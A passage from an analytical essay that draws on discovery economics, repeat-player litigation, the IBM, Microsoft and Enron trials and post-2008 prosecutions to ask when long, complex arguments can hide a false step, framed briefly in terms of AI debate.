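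The court in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) approved older forms of technology-assisted review. But according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026), no authority had yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents a party must produce.

### Steering the search and inspecting it

The party that hands over documents usually runs the software and may not want the search to succeed. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) acknowledges that reviewers in a lawsuit may have limited incentive to search as well as they can. A party could benefit from a poor search without knowing what the search missed.

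Guha and colleagues identify several ways to deliberately make a search worse. Lawyers could leave a mailing list out of the seed set, so that the software never learns to recognise relevant emails from it. They could alter a document so that the software misreads it, or stop the search too early. A company that has litigated many similar cases could test different tools on its old documents and learn where each one fails.

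Combining several requests in one search can produce high overall recall even when the software misses most of the documents on one topic. Suppose 9,500 relevant documents concern marketing and 500 concern safety. If the software finds 7,980 of the marketing documents and 20 of the safety documents, it has found 8,000 of the 10,000, so its overall recall is 80%, but its recall on safety is only 4%. Measuring each topic separately would reveal this, and Guha and colleagues recommend more detailed measures of this kind. They conclude that abuse is possible but preventable with the right review process.

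Opposing parties often want to inspect how the software was trained. In *Winfield v. City of New York*, a suit alleging that an affordable housing programme discriminated against minority applicants, the plaintiffs complained that the city had trained its software badly. The judge disagreed, but reviewed the process privately and ordered the city to give more details about the training. Defence lawyers object that plaintiffs use demands for transparency to raise costs and obtain confidential information.

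Guha and colleagues favour better evidence about a search's results over full access to the process. Such evidence may matter more with language models, which rely on written instructions for much of the guidance that training examples used to provide. Redgrave let Cormack and Grossman analyse its data but kept its instructions confidential. Independent approval of the tools would help, but *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* reports that no organisation was certifying them in January 2021.

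### Whether cheaper review means more documents

Cheaper review could lead parties to hand over more documents, particularly if they stop paying people to check what the software selects. The evidence for this is indirect. The percentages reported for Redgrave's sample of 1,000 documents imply that the language model selected about 224 documents and the human reviewers about 120. A party that handed over the model's selection without reading it would have produced nearly twice as many documents, including about 160 irrelevant ones instead of 73.

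Parties still have reason to read documents before releasing them, because some are privileged, such as confidential legal advice. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) explains that technology-assisted review has been less effective at finding privileged documents than relevant ones, so many lawyers still check for privilege by hand. Overproduction can also weaken a party's claim to privilege. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2010 case in which a plaintiff produced over 30% more documents than it should have, and the court counted this towards finding that it had waived its privilege.

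Recipients can use the software too, as Metro did with Acciona's list. In the earlier example, a company dumps 100,000 emails on its opponent, and 2,000 of them are relevant. Reading them all costs $100,000. At 80% recall and 50% precision, the opponent would read 3,200 emails for $3,200, plus the cost of the software and its training. The dump would no longer exhaust the opponent's budget, but the search would still miss 400 relevant emails, possibly including the one the company hoped to bury.

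### Relevant documents and false inferences

These experiments mostly tested decisions about single documents. Relativity's *aiR for Review* explains that its language model reviews each document independently, without learning from previous ones. An error in an argument may not appear in any single document. Suppose a company claims that it earned $1 million in March from a sale. The invoice is dated March, but the shipping record shows that the goods left in May, and under the contract the sale is complete only when the goods ship. All three documents are genuine and relevant. The error is inferring March revenue from the invoice, and someone has to compare the documents to see it.

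A lawyer could give a language model all three documents and ask whether the company's claim follows. But recall and precision in document review don't measure how well a model does this. Cameron points out that when Redgrave's expert changed his mind, nobody checked whether the model's reasons were sound or merely persuasive.

The difficulty is greater when every document is relevant. If an engineer's 300-step calculation contains one false step, a perfect search for documents about the calculation would return all 300 steps.

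## Attrition by richer and repeat litigants, and the long antitrust trials

Software makes documents cheaper to read, but a lawsuit also needs lawyers, witnesses and experts. A party with a sound claim can run out of money before a judge hears it, and an opponent who expects this has a reason to prolong the case.

### Why repeat players come out ahead

Money is only part of such an opponent's advantage. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, divided litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases. An injured driver is a one-shotter, and the insurance company is a repeat player. Galanter's typical repeat player has little at stake in any one case and enough money to pursue its long-term interests. (A destitute drinker whom the police keep arresting also goes to court often, but gains little from the experience.)

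Some of the repeat player's advantages exist before a dispute begins. It writes the standard contract, keeps the records and already knows the specialists. It may also know the court staff. Galanter quotes a study of a small claims court whose clerk scheduled cases around the creditors who used the court most, and was more receptive to their version of events than to the debtors'.

Repeat players can also take risks that a one-shotter can't. Suppose an injured driver has an even chance of winning $200,000. The claim is worth $100,000 on average, but a driver with hospital bills may accept a guaranteed $60,000. An insurer with 1,000 such claims is barely affected by losing any one of them. If every driver accepts, the insurer pays about $40 million less than it would expect to pay at trial.

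Repeat litigants can also choose which cases a court decides. A settlement usually sets no precedent, so a company can settle with a claimant whose case might produce an unfavorable rule and fight one whose case might produce a favorable rule. A one-time litigant has no reason to care about the next case, so they take the money. Galanter cites figures showing that the US government took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought.

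Galanter called his essay speculative. He also noted one bargaining advantage of one-shotters, who can fight without fear of reprisals because they will never deal with the opponent again.

### What win rates can show

Later researchers tested the argument by counting who won. Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, sampled 5,904 decisions of 16 state supreme courts. Songer, Sheehan and Haire (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?*, randomly sampled published decisions of the federal courts of appeals.

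Appeal courts usually uphold the lower court's decision, so a party that mostly defends appeals will often win regardless of its strength. Both studies therefore calculated a net advantage, which is a party's success rate in its own appeals minus its opponents' success rate in appeals against it. The federal government won 51.3% of its appeals and its opponents won 25.7% of theirs, a net advantage of 25.6 percentage points.

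| Type of party | State supreme courts, 1870–1970 | Federal appeals courts, 1925–1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | not measured | +25.6 |
| State and local government | +11.8 (states and large cities), −1.6 (small towns) | +15.6 |
| Business | +3.1 (companies), −5.4 (individual owners) | −2.8 |
| Individuals | −1.5 | −12.6 |

Governments account for most of the pattern. When businesses faced individuals in the federal appeals courts, their net advantage was only 6.3 points, compared with 34.5 for the federal government. Governments might do well for reasons other than stamina, such as the many weak appeals that convicted defendants bring. But after allowing for criminal cases and the judges' political parties, Songer and colleagues still found that each step up a four-point scale, from individual to business to state to federal government, multiplied an appellant's odds of success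 by 1.39.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* found that litigants with more resources did not consistently do better in the US Supreme Court. Songer and colleagues also cite a study of the Philippine Supreme Court in which individuals did better than governments or businesses.

A larger problem is that these studies count only cases that a court decided. More than 90% of filed cases are settled or dropped, according to *An Economic Model of Legal Discovery* (Cooter and Rubinfeld, 1994). Wheeler and colleagues had to leave out every appeal that the parties settled or abandoned. They also describe an argument that win rates should show no pattern, because if lawyers on both sides can recognise a one-sided case, they will settle it, and only close cases will reach judgment.

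Win rates at trial are poor evidence about whether a company wears down its opponents. Suppose 1,000 people have sound claims against a company. It wears down 900 of them, who settle for a tenth of what they are owed, and the other 100 go to trial and win half the time. The trial results would look even, although attrition decided nine claims in ten. A company can also win most of its trials without having worn anybody down, if it settles all its weak cases.

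### Requests that are cheap to send

Cooter and Rubinfeld explain that discovery can create these pressures even when nobody lies. Because the other side pays most of the cost of answering, a party will keep requesting documents as long as each request adds more to the value of its claim than it costs to send. If a request costs $1,000 to send and $30,000 to answer, and adds $5,000 to the claim, a rational plaintiff will send it, and the two sides together will spend $31,000 for a $5,000 gain.

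Easterbrook argued that requests can also serve as threats to extract a settlement. In Cooter and Rubinfeld's model, the two sides evenly split whatever they save by settling, so each extra dollar of cost that a plaintiff can threaten to impose raises the settlement by 50 cents. The threat works only if the defendant believes it, which favours a plaintiff who sues often and wants a reputation for toughness.

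Both sides can make such threats, and John Setear, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, compared the result to an arms race. *The Shock of Discovery* (Peyre and Olson, 1988), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, summarises his account. Each side's ability to retaliate with its own requests sometimes produces restraint, but Setear expected restraint to fail because of how litigation works.

The problem has the form of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, even though both would do better if neither attacked. Suppose a barrage of requests costs $10,000 to write and $100,000 to answer, and shifts the settlement by $40,000 in the sender's favour. If only one side sends a barrage, it gains $30,000 and the other loses $140,000. If both do, the shifts cancel out and each loses $110,000. A party is therefore $30,000 better off sending a barrage than holding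 back, whatever the other side does.

Over many rounds of discovery, fear of retaliation can keep both sides from making abusive requests. But nobody can retaliate against requests sent just before discovery closes. Each side then has less reason to hold back in the weeks before that, and the same reasoning extends back towards the start. Abuse is also hard to punish when it looks like diligence. Judge Easterbrook, commenting on Setear's paper, said that hardly anyone except the sender can tell a good request from a bad one.

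In a poll for the conference where Setear spoke, 73% of federal judges and 64% of state judges said lawyers' use of discovery to intimidate opponents or raise the stakes was a major cause of excessive costs. Judge Jack Weinstein disagreed, saying he saw little serious abuse. The poll recorded judges' impressions, and the Federal Judicial Center's later cost survey suggests that any such abuse is concentrated in a minority of cases.

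Cooter and Rubinfeld would make the party that sends discovery requests pay the cost of answering them above a set threshold. If reasonable requests cost one side $2,000 to answer and the other $1,000, the threshold would be $1,500, and each side would pay $1,500 in total. They rejected making the sender pay the whole cost because a plaintiff often needs much more information than it has to disclose. An injured person, for example, would have to pay for the search of a company's files.

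### A sound claim that is not worth proving

Suppose a faulty oven burns down part of a bakery and causes $60,000 of damage. The manufacturer's tests revealed the fault, but the baker doesn't have the results. With those results and an engineer to explain them, the baker would have an 80% chance of winning, so the claim would be worth $48,000 on average. Getting that evidence costs $35,000, and each side pays its own costs. The baker expects to come out $13,000 ahead, and sues.

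The manufacturer then spends $100,000 contesting every request, which raises the baker's costs to $55,000. Pursuing the claim would now lose the baker $7,000 on average, so it makes sense to drop it if the baker foresees this. The manufacturer spends more than the $60,000 at stake because 20 other bakers own the same oven, and their claims are worth $960,000 together. Tobacco companies are the best-known users of this strategy.

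Judges can see this happening and still be unable to stop it. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, quote a 1995 opinion by Judge Richard Posner in a case about alleged race and age discrimination. Posner wrote that employers have reason to spend heavily on defending such cases to deter others, while the likely award rarely repays the cost of gathering evidence. He saw "no basis for confidence" that the company had not discriminated, but the employee had presented too little evidence, perhaps because he couldn't afford more. Posner still thought courts needed the same procedures to tell real claims from spurious ones.

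Lawyers and legislators have found several ways to help the weaker side, and the bakery example shows where each one stops working.

Under a contingency fee, the lawyer is paid only if the client wins, often with about a third of the award. Cooter and Rubinfeld compare this to a perfect capital market, but even in a perfect market, investors won't finance a case they expect to lose money on. The baker's lawyer could expect $16,000 for a case that costs $55,000. Contingency fees work better for large claims. They also let a one-shotter hire a lawyer who regularly handles similar cases, and Grossman and colleagues point out that this gives the client some of the advantages of a repeat player.

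A class action combines many similar claims. If all 21 bakers sued together and spent $200,000 on proof, their claims would easily be worth pursuing. But a court must first agree that the claims are similar enough, and the manufacturer's standard contract may require private arbitration. In 2011, the US Supreme Court allowed companies to use arbitration clauses to block class actions as well.

Litigation funders pay the costs of a claim in return for a share of the award. They can help a baker who has a profitable claim but can't raise the $35,000 to pursue it. They have no reason to spend $55,000 on a claim worth $48,000. Even when a funded claim succeeds, costs and the funder's share can take most of what the claimants recover, as they did in the subpostmasters' case against the Post Office.

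Fee shifting makes the loser pay the winner's costs, as English courts usually do. This turns the baker's expected $7,000 loss into a gain:

0.8 × $60,000 − 0.2 × ($55,000 + $100,000) = $17,000

But the baker now has a one in five chance of losing $155,000, which could close the bakery, while the manufacturer could absorb a similar loss. Some American civil rights and consumer laws avoid this by letting successful plaintiffs recover their lawyers' fees. If such a law covered all the baker's costs, and the baker never had to pay the manufacturer's, the expected gain would be $37,000, though somebody would still have to pay the bills until the case ended.

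More money would solve the baker's problem. Anyone willing to spend $55,000 could obtain the test results, and the manufacturer had them from the start, so the case does not meet the third condition for an obfuscated argument. Money helps much less when neither side knows where the error is. Doubling both budgets would let the parties check twice as many steps, but one more round of Barnes and Christiano's recipe also doubles the number of steps to check.

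The distinction is less clear when finding the truth is expensive for everyone. Finding out whether a chemical causes a rare cancer might take a study that costs more than all the claims are worth, and the manufacturer may not know the answer either. Such a case could meet the third condition, although the difficulty would come from missing evidence, not from the length of the arguments.

### When both sides can pay

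LoPucki and Weyrauch argue in *A Theory of Legal Strategy* that the facts often don't decide lawsuits, even between rich parties. A complex case may involve hundreds of decisions and side issues, each with a small chance of determining the result. If 100 independent issues each have a 1% chance of being decisive, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be. A skilled lawyer can therefore gain an advantage by raising more issues than the opponent can handle.

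LoPucki and Weyrauch's main example is the fight between the oil companies Pennzoil and Texaco over the purchase of Getty Oil. Pennzoil first sued in Delaware, where Texaco failed to file a formal answer, so Pennzoil could withdraw the case without the court's permission. It did so without warning and refiled 15 minutes later in Houston, where a jury awarded it $10.53 billion. LoPucki and Weyrauch think Pennzoil would probably have lost in Delaware. Texaco could afford excellent lawyers, and more money would not have made up for the missed filing.

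*United States v. IBM* is the standard example of a trial that outlasted its purpose. The Justice Department sued in January 1969, accusing IBM of monopolising the market for general-purpose computers. The trial opened in May 1975 before a judge without a jury. By January 1982, it had taken about 700 days in court and produced more than 100,000 pages of transcript without a verdict. William Baxter, the new head of the department's antitrust division, then dropped the case, calling it without merit. By then IBM was selling personal computers, which had not existed when the case began, and a remedy designed for the market of 1969 would have made little sense.

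IBM could benefit from delay, because it would not be broken up while the case continued. Its lead lawyer, Thomas Barr, had trained under Bruce Bromley, who once boasted to an audience of judges that he could prolong the simplest antitrust case almost forever. IBM also made its documents harder for the government to search. Government lawyers were using a computerised index of the documents built by Control Data, a competitor involved in a separate lawsuit with IBM. The two companies settled that lawsuit in 1973, and Control Data destroyed the index as part of the settlement.

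But the government took nearly three years to present its case, almost half the trial. It had chosen to put a whole industry's history in dispute, and the judge let lawyers read long depositions aloud. Barr's thoroughness is also weak evidence of stalling. Nicholas Katzenbach, IBM's general counsel, recalled that for Barr "there was no such thing as being over prepared", and a lawyer defending an innocent company might work the same way. IBM's strategy probably lengthened the case, but it can't explain most of the length by itself.

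Competitors who brought similar claims against IBM finished their trials in weeks or months, and IBM won most of the cases that reached a final judgment. This suggests a court could have heard the evidence much faster. These outcomes don't settle whether the government was right, so we can't show that *IBM* meets even the first condition, that the long argument was for a false conclusion.

The government's case against Microsoft moved much faster. In May 1998, the Justice Department and a group of states accused the company of illegally protecting the monopoly of its Windows operating system, partly by crushing Netscape's web browser. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson initially limited each side to 12 witnesses and had them give their main testimony in writing, so court time went mostly to cross-examination. The trial began that October and took less than a year. In June 2001, seven appeal judges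 unanimously upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly. They rejected other parts of the ruling and cancelled Jackson's order to break up the company, partly because he had talked to reporters about the case.

Strict limits can exclude the overlapping evidence that makes a true case robust, but Microsoft's internal emails reduced that risk. Executives had written about using Windows to defeat Netscape, and the government's lawyers could compare those messages with the company's testimony. A judge can check such a contradiction without deciding which economist has the better model of the software market. The approach depends on somebody having written the damaging fact down, so it would not have helped if Microsoft's executives had been as unsure as everyone else about where the flaw in their case was.

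### Too complex for a jury

Both of those cases had a judge and no jury. In 1978 a jury deadlocked after a months-long trial over claims by Memorex, another IBM competitor. The foreman told the judge that a qualified jury would need to understand computers, law and economics.

A federal appeals court accepted a version of that argument in 1980, in the *Japanese Electronic Products* litigation. Zenith and another American manufacturer alleged that Japanese companies had conspired for about 20 years to drive out American firms by selling televisions cheaply in the United States and covering the losses with high prices in Japan. Discovery had lasted nine years and produced millions of documents, and the trial was likely to take another year.

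The US Constitution guarantees a jury in many civil cases, but it also guarantees due process. The court reasoned that jurors who can't understand the evidence or the legal rules can't decide rationally, and that making a party accept their verdict would deny it due process. It said a judge deciding whether a case was too complex for a jury should consider the case's overall size, the difficulty of its concepts, and whether it could be divided into separate parts. The court thought a judge would cope better than a jury because judges have more experience and can reopen the trial to clear up a point. A different appeals court had refused to create an exception to the jury right for complex cases a year earlier, and the Supreme Court has never adopted one.

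The jury studies described earlier give the 1980 decision little support, although none of them involved nine years of discovery. The argument also applies only to overload, not to errors that neither side can find.

No jury heard the case. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the alleged conspiracy made little economic sense. The companies would have had to lose money for two decades with no good prospect of recovering it, so Zenith needed stronger evidence to get a trial. The majority relied on this short, independent reason to doubt the conclusion, much as Barnes used the impossibility of perpetual motion against an argument about water jets. It did not work through the plaintiffs' long expert report to find a false step. But economics is less certain than physics, and the dissenting justices thought a jury should have been allowed to weigh the report.

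## How prosecutors simplified the Enron case

In the Japanese television case, the Supreme Court found a short reason to doubt a long argument. The prosecutors of Enron's former chief executives, Jeffrey Skilling and Kenneth Lay, needed a similarly short argument, but theirs had to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Enron, a Houston energy company, had become the seventh largest corporation in the United States before it went bankrupt in December 2001. It had entered into about 3,500 complex transactions, and its auditors and lawyers had approved some of the most suspicious ones. The jury still convicted both men in 2006. Whether simplifying a case in this way could defeat an obfuscated argument depends on how the prosecutors knew what to leave out.

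### How Enron hid its losses

Much of the fraud relied on companies that looked independent of Enron but were not. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, ran a partnership called LJM, which bought assets that Enron wanted to get rid of before the end of a quarter. Judge Prado (2009) describes one of these sales in *United States of America v. Jeffrey K Skilling*. In 1999 Enron couldn't find an outside buyer for its interest in a Brazilian power plant, so LJM bought it. Prosecutors said that Skilling had privately promised Fastow that LJM wouldn't lose money. Enron later bought the interest back at full price plus 13%. A buyer who can't lose money has in effect made a loan, so Enron should not have recorded a sale.

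The Raptors were a set of companies that were supposed to cover Enron's losses when its investments fell in value. For this to count in the accounts, prosecutors said, an outside investor had to own at least 3% of a Raptor's equity and risk losing it. LJM acted as the outside investor and put in $30 million. Enron then paid the Raptors $41 million for an option on its own shares, and the Raptors passed the money to LJM. LJM then had its $30 million back, an $11 million profit and nothing at risk. Enron was insuring itself, mostly with its own stock. According to the prosecution, the arrangement kept nearly $500 million of losses off Enron's books in 2000.

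Fastow kept a three-page handwritten list, which he called "Global Galactic", of the promises left out of the formal contracts. An accountant who saw only the contracts might have found nothing wrong, because the false step was a promise they didn't mention. But anyone who knew about the promise could explain the problem in a sentence.

### The Broadband trial

In April 2005, prosecutors put five executives of Enron's broadband division on trial. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Scott Yeager*, one of the five was accused of inflating Enron's share price by deceiving the public about a planned fibre-optic network. Although this was already an accusation of lying to investors, jurors couldn't tell whether a claim about the network was a lie until they had worked out what the network and its software could do. A press report carried by CorpWatch said the trial became an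 often mind-numbing exercise in technical jargon.

The Enron Broadband trial lasted 13 weeks. The jury deliberated for four days on 164 counts, which is less than 12 minutes per count even at eight hours a day. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Broadband Case Ends in Deadlock* reported that the jury acquitted three of the defendants on some charges and deadlocked on everything else, including every charge against the other two.

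Prosecutors then split the case into three and brought fewer charges. Kevin Howard and Michael Krautz, the two finance executives, each faced five counts instead of 15. Their 2006 retrial concerned a single deal, in which Enron had sold a share of the future profits from a video-on-demand venture with Blockbuster. The jury convicted Howard and acquitted Krautz, according to JURIST's *Ex-Enron executive found guilty, another acquitted in broadband scheme trial* (2006). Cutting the charges had produced a verdict on both men, but CBS News reported that the jurors deliberated a few hours longer than the jury that had just convicted Skilling and Lay.

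### "Lies and choices"

In *Behind the scenes of the Enron trial*, John Hueston (2007), a lead prosecutor in the Skilling and Lay trial, described how weak the case had looked. No "smoking gun" document implicated either man. Lay didn't use email and Skilling rarely did. The most incriminating document was the Global Galactic list, but only Fastow and Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, had initialled it. Both defendants had relied on lawyers and auditors. Skilling had even offered to return to Enron shortly before it collapsed, which seemed odd for someone who had committed fraud.

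Causey was due to stand trial with Skilling and Lay, but a few weeks before it began he pleaded guilty to one count of securities fraud. Prosecutors dropped four charges against Skilling that involved Causey and removed 17 accounting witnesses from their list. They could now spend less time proving that particular accounting treatments were fraudulent and more time proving that Skilling and Lay had known about Enron's problems and lied about them.

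The trial opened on 30 January 2006. CBS News reported that Hueston told the jury, "It is not about accounting. It is about lies and choices." The legal analyst Cohen, in *Prosecutors Keep It Simple*, noted that jurors heard nothing about Enron's off-balance-sheet companies until a third of the way through the opening statement. Hueston didn't mention Fastow for almost an hour.

Two recordings show how this differed from the Broadband trial. On 15 March 2001, Skilling told employees that the revenue opportunity Enron had seen in broadband was "gone". Eight days later he told investors that the broadband business was "looking good", according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Jurors could compare the two statements without knowing anything about fibre-optic networks.

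The prosecutors still needed firsthand witnesses. Fastow could describe what Skilling and Lay knew, but he had stolen from the company, and Hueston thought Fastow's word alone would not be enough. Hueston wanted support from a senior executive with a cleaner record and chose Ben Glisan, the former treasurer, who had designed the Raptors.

Glisan had pleaded guilty in 2003 in return for a sentence of at most five years, without agreeing to help prosecutors. They compelled him to testify before a grand jury, promised only that his answers would not be used against him, and did not meet him beforehand. They did this to show that he had nothing to gain from pleasing them. The blog post *Lay-Skilling, Week Eight* called it disingenuous to present Glisan in a similar way at an earlier Enron trial, arguing that he had first played down his role and changed his story after his indictment.

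Famous Trials' *Strategy for the Enron Investigation* summarises other choices that Hueston made. The first witness was Mark Koenig, the former head of investor relations, who could explain complicated deals in simple terms. Another witness, Christopher Loehr, had worked with Fastow and supported parts of his account of the side deals. Prosecutors called as few people as they could, since every witness gave the defence another chance to confuse the jury. For example, they called the corporate secretary, who had attended the board's meetings, instead of several directors.

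When the defendants testified, prosecutors again chose points that the jury could follow without understanding how the Raptors worked. They confronted Skilling with backdated cheques, and showed that Lay had sold far more Enron stock than he needed to meet his lenders' demands. Hueston also got Lay to admit that he had tried to contact witnesses during the trial.

### Denying that there was a fraud

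Skilling's lawyer, Daniel Petrocelli, told the jury that nobody had falsified Enron's accounts. The defence admitted only that Fastow and a few others had stolen from the company. It blamed the bankruptcy on a panic among investors and lenders.

Most executives in this position had chosen a different defence. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, admitted that his company had committed fraud but said his subordinates had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. But The Christian Science Monitor's *In Enron trial, a novel* explains that juries had rejected similar claims from other chief executives. Skilling and Lay would also have struggled to argue that they were capable managers who had missed an enormous fraud.

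But their denial was fragile in the sense Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their work on debate. It depended on almost every suspicious transaction being honest, so the prosecution could refute it by proving that one was dishonest. A defence based on ignorance could have survived that proof.

The defence also used a great deal of material. Prosecutors had played short clips of Skilling and Lay reassuring investors, and Petrocelli responded with the full recordings. Koenig had spent two days answering the prosecution's questions, but four days into cross-examination, after several hour-long tapes, he still had at least another day to go, according to the Los Angeles Times (2006).

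A lawyer quoted in Pasha's *Enron's defense could be brilliant... or crazy* thought that overwhelming jurors with detail might make them miss the prosecution's theme. Full recordings can also correct a misleading clip, and in these recordings the executives did mention some of the company's problems, so an innocent defendant would also have had good reason to play them. They were still tiring to listen to, and jurors seemed to lose concentration at other times too. When Lay's lawyer questioned Glisan about the accounting, CNNMoney (2006) counted how many jurors had their heads down.

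The two sides behaved much as Perez-Richet and Prady's model predicts for a criminal trial. One of the experts interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton also thought complexity favoured the defence.

In May 2006 the jury convicted Lay on all six counts. It convicted Skilling on 19 counts and acquitted him on nine counts of insider trading. The mixed verdict suggests that jurors considered at least some of the charges separately. Prosecutors can't have won by exhausting the defendants' resources, because the two men had spent an estimated $30 million on their defence.

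The simplified trial still lasted 15 weeks, two weeks longer than the Broadband trial. The prosecutors had mainly reduced what the jury needed to understand, and had brought 34 counts to a verdict instead of 164.

The trials differed in more than complexity. Skilling and Lay were much more prominent than the Broadband defendants, the evidence was different, and both men damaged themselves by testifying. Any of these could explain their convictions, and the split verdict in the Howard and Krautz retrial shows that a simplified case can still fail.

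### Several hundred million pages

Skilling appealed, partly over the volume of documents prosecutors had disclosed. American prosecutors must give defendants any important evidence in their favour under the *Brady* rule, named after a 1963 Supreme Court case. Skilling's prosecutors had given the defence access to a file of several hundred million pages without identifying any documents as favourable. He argued that this hid the helpful evidence as effectively as withholding it.

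Reading the whole file would have been impossible. At one page a minute, 100 lawyers each working 2,000 hours a year would need about 25 years to read 300 million pages.

The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit rejected the argument in January 2009. Prado wrote for the court that the file was electronic and searchable. Prosecutors had also supplied indexes, access to databases from earlier Enron lawsuits, and a set of documents they thought important to their case or possibly useful to Skilling's. The court saw no evidence that they had found something helpful to Skilling and hidden it in the file. It said they were "in no better position" than Skilling to find such evidence, and it had to assume that they didn't know about any that remained there either.

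The court said that a large file could still break the rule if prosecutors padded it with pointless material, made it unduly hard to use, or hid a document in it that they knew was favourable to the defence. Justice Elwood later took a similar approach in *Acciona*.

Prosecutors had a good answer to an accusation of concealment if they knew no more about the file than the defense did, but the file could still have contained something useful. Neither side could have read all of it to find a page that would have cleared Skilling of a charge, and a search would have worked only if somebody could guess what the page said. That comes close to the third condition for an obfuscated argument. The difference is that the volume would have harmed an innocent defendant, and the prosecution's case didn't consist of the file. Skilling also knew more than the prosecutors about what he had done and who might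 have recorded it, so he probably had a better idea of where to look.

His complaint about Fastow's interviews concerned notes that were not in the open file. The government had interviewed Fastow for several hundred hours but gave the defence only summaries, withholding almost 420 pages of handwritten notes. It had handed over the notes by the time of the appeal, and the court found no violation of the *Brady* rule on this complaint either.

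### Why the simple story was available

Hueston could leave out most of Enron's transactions because he had witnesses who knew which ones were false and why. Fastow knew about the promises to LJM, and Glisan knew how the Raptors worked. Enron's case therefore fails the third condition. The prosecutors had to persuade these people to talk and then a jury to believe them, but they didn't have to search thousands of deals for an error nobody knew about.

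If Enron had instead overstated its profits because everyone at the company believed one mistaken assumption in a pricing model, its accounts would have been just as wrong, but Skilling would not have been lying when he praised them. Prosecutors would have had no private conversation to contrast with his public statements, and no insider with anything to confess. Someone who makes an obfuscated argument may also have no faulty step to confess. A prosecutor could still try to prove that this person didn't believe the conclusion, but the judge of an AI debate needs to know whether the answer is right, and a debater's sincerity is only indirect evidence of that.

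Insiders are also less independent than one might assume from their number. Several of the prosecution's witnesses had pleaded guilty and hoped for shorter sentences, so they shared a reason to say what prosecutors wanted to hear. Prosecutors told the jury that Fastow had no reason to lie because he would serve ten years, but a judge later gave him about six. Skilling also claimed that the government had frightened off potential defense witnesses. The trial judge held a hearing on the most serious allegations and found that Skilling had not proved them, and the appeals court agreed.

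The recordings of Skilling's own statements did not have this problem, because they were made before the investigation and not in exchange for a lighter sentence. Together with the insiders' testimony, they gave the jury two fairly separate reasons to reach the same conclusion.

### Whether a lie proves the accounting was wrong

In his closing argument, Petrocelli objected that prosecutors had avoided the central charge of conspiracy and talked instead about Enron's collapse and its aggressive culture. He told jurors that the prosecution had not asked a single witness about being in a conspiracy, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2006). "Failure is not a crime," he added, according to the Los Angeles Times. If Enron's accounting was lawful, some of the statements that prosecutors called lies might have been true, or at worst too optimistic. A trial that is "not about accounting" may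 never settle whether they were lies.

How much the objection matters depends on the charge. With the Brazilian power plant, the alleged lie and the accounting error were the same thing. If Skilling promised that LJM couldn't lose money, Enron hadn't made a genuine sale, and jurors didn't need an accounting expert to see why. But they had to decide whether to believe Fastow's claim that Skilling made the promise, which Skilling denied.

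The objection is stronger for the losses of Enron's retail energy business. In 2001 the company moved some of these losses into its much larger wholesale division. Skilling told investors the wholesale staff were better at managing the risks, while prosecutors said the only purpose was to hide the losses. Jurors could conclude that he had lied about his reasons without deciding whether the transfer broke an accounting rule. That may have been enough for a charge of misleading investors, but it would not establish whether Enron's accounts were correct.

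The Raptors fall somewhere in between. Glisan testified that Skilling had told the board he supported them only to get around accounting rules. The Los Angeles Times reported that, under cross-examination, Glisan conceded that Skilling had never said aloud that anything about them was improper. Executives may look for legal ways around a rule, so a jury would need to know something about the accounting before treating Skilling's remark to the board as a confession.

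The same techniques would also work against an innocent executive who ran a complicated business, sounded evasive on the witness stand and had backdated a few cheques, because simplification makes an accusation easier to follow whether or not it is true. Simplification was useful in this trial because jurors could check evidence such as the two recordings, and the defence could challenge the simplified account.

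### After the verdict

Lay died on 5 July 2006, before he was sentenced or could appeal. Under the usual rule in such cases, the court vacated his conviction and dismissed the indictment without finding him innocent.

The judge sentenced Skilling to 24 years and four months in prison. His appeal partly concerned a law against depriving others of "the intangible right of honest services", a phrase Congress had left undefined. The conspiracy charge listed this as one of three possible aims, alongside securities fraud and depriving Enron and its shareholders of money or property. The jury didn't specify which aim it had accepted. In 2009 the Fifth Circuit upheld the honest-services theory and the convictions, but ordered a new sentence.

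In June 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the honest-services fraud law covers only bribes and kickbacks, which prosecutors had not accused Skilling of taking. Hueston had stressed in his opening statement that an executive owes loyalty to the people who trust him. That idea was easy for a jury to grasp, but it was too broad to support this kind of charge. The ruling did not limit charges of lying to investors, and in 2011 the Fifth Circuit upheld the convictions again because it found overwhelming evidence that Skilling had conspired to commit securities fraud. Two years later, after he agreed to give up further appeals, a judge reduced his sentence to 14 years.

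## Why few executives were prosecuted after the 2008 crisis

Prosecutors in the Enron case could simplify a complicated fraud because insiders showed them which deals were false. The financial crisis of 2008 did far more damage, yet American prosecutors brought hardly any senior bankers to trial. The crisis began with subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit. Banks packaged these loans into securities and sold many of them with triple-A ratings, which marked them as very low risk. When borrowers stopped paying, the securities lost much of their value and several large financial companies collapsed.

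One would expect so few trials if bankers had hidden their lies in products that nobody could understand, but also if few bankers had lied or if nobody had investigated properly.

### The record in America and abroad

In the first major American trial, a jury acquitted Ralph Cioffi and Matthew Tannin, who ran two hedge funds at the investment bank Bear Stearns, in November 2009. Kareem Serageldin, who ran a bond-trading group at Credit Suisse, pleaded guilty in 2013 to conspiring to falsify the bank's records and received 30 months in prison. In ProPublica's *The Rise of Corporate Impunity*, Jesse Eisinger called him the only Wall Street executive jailed for his part in the crisis.

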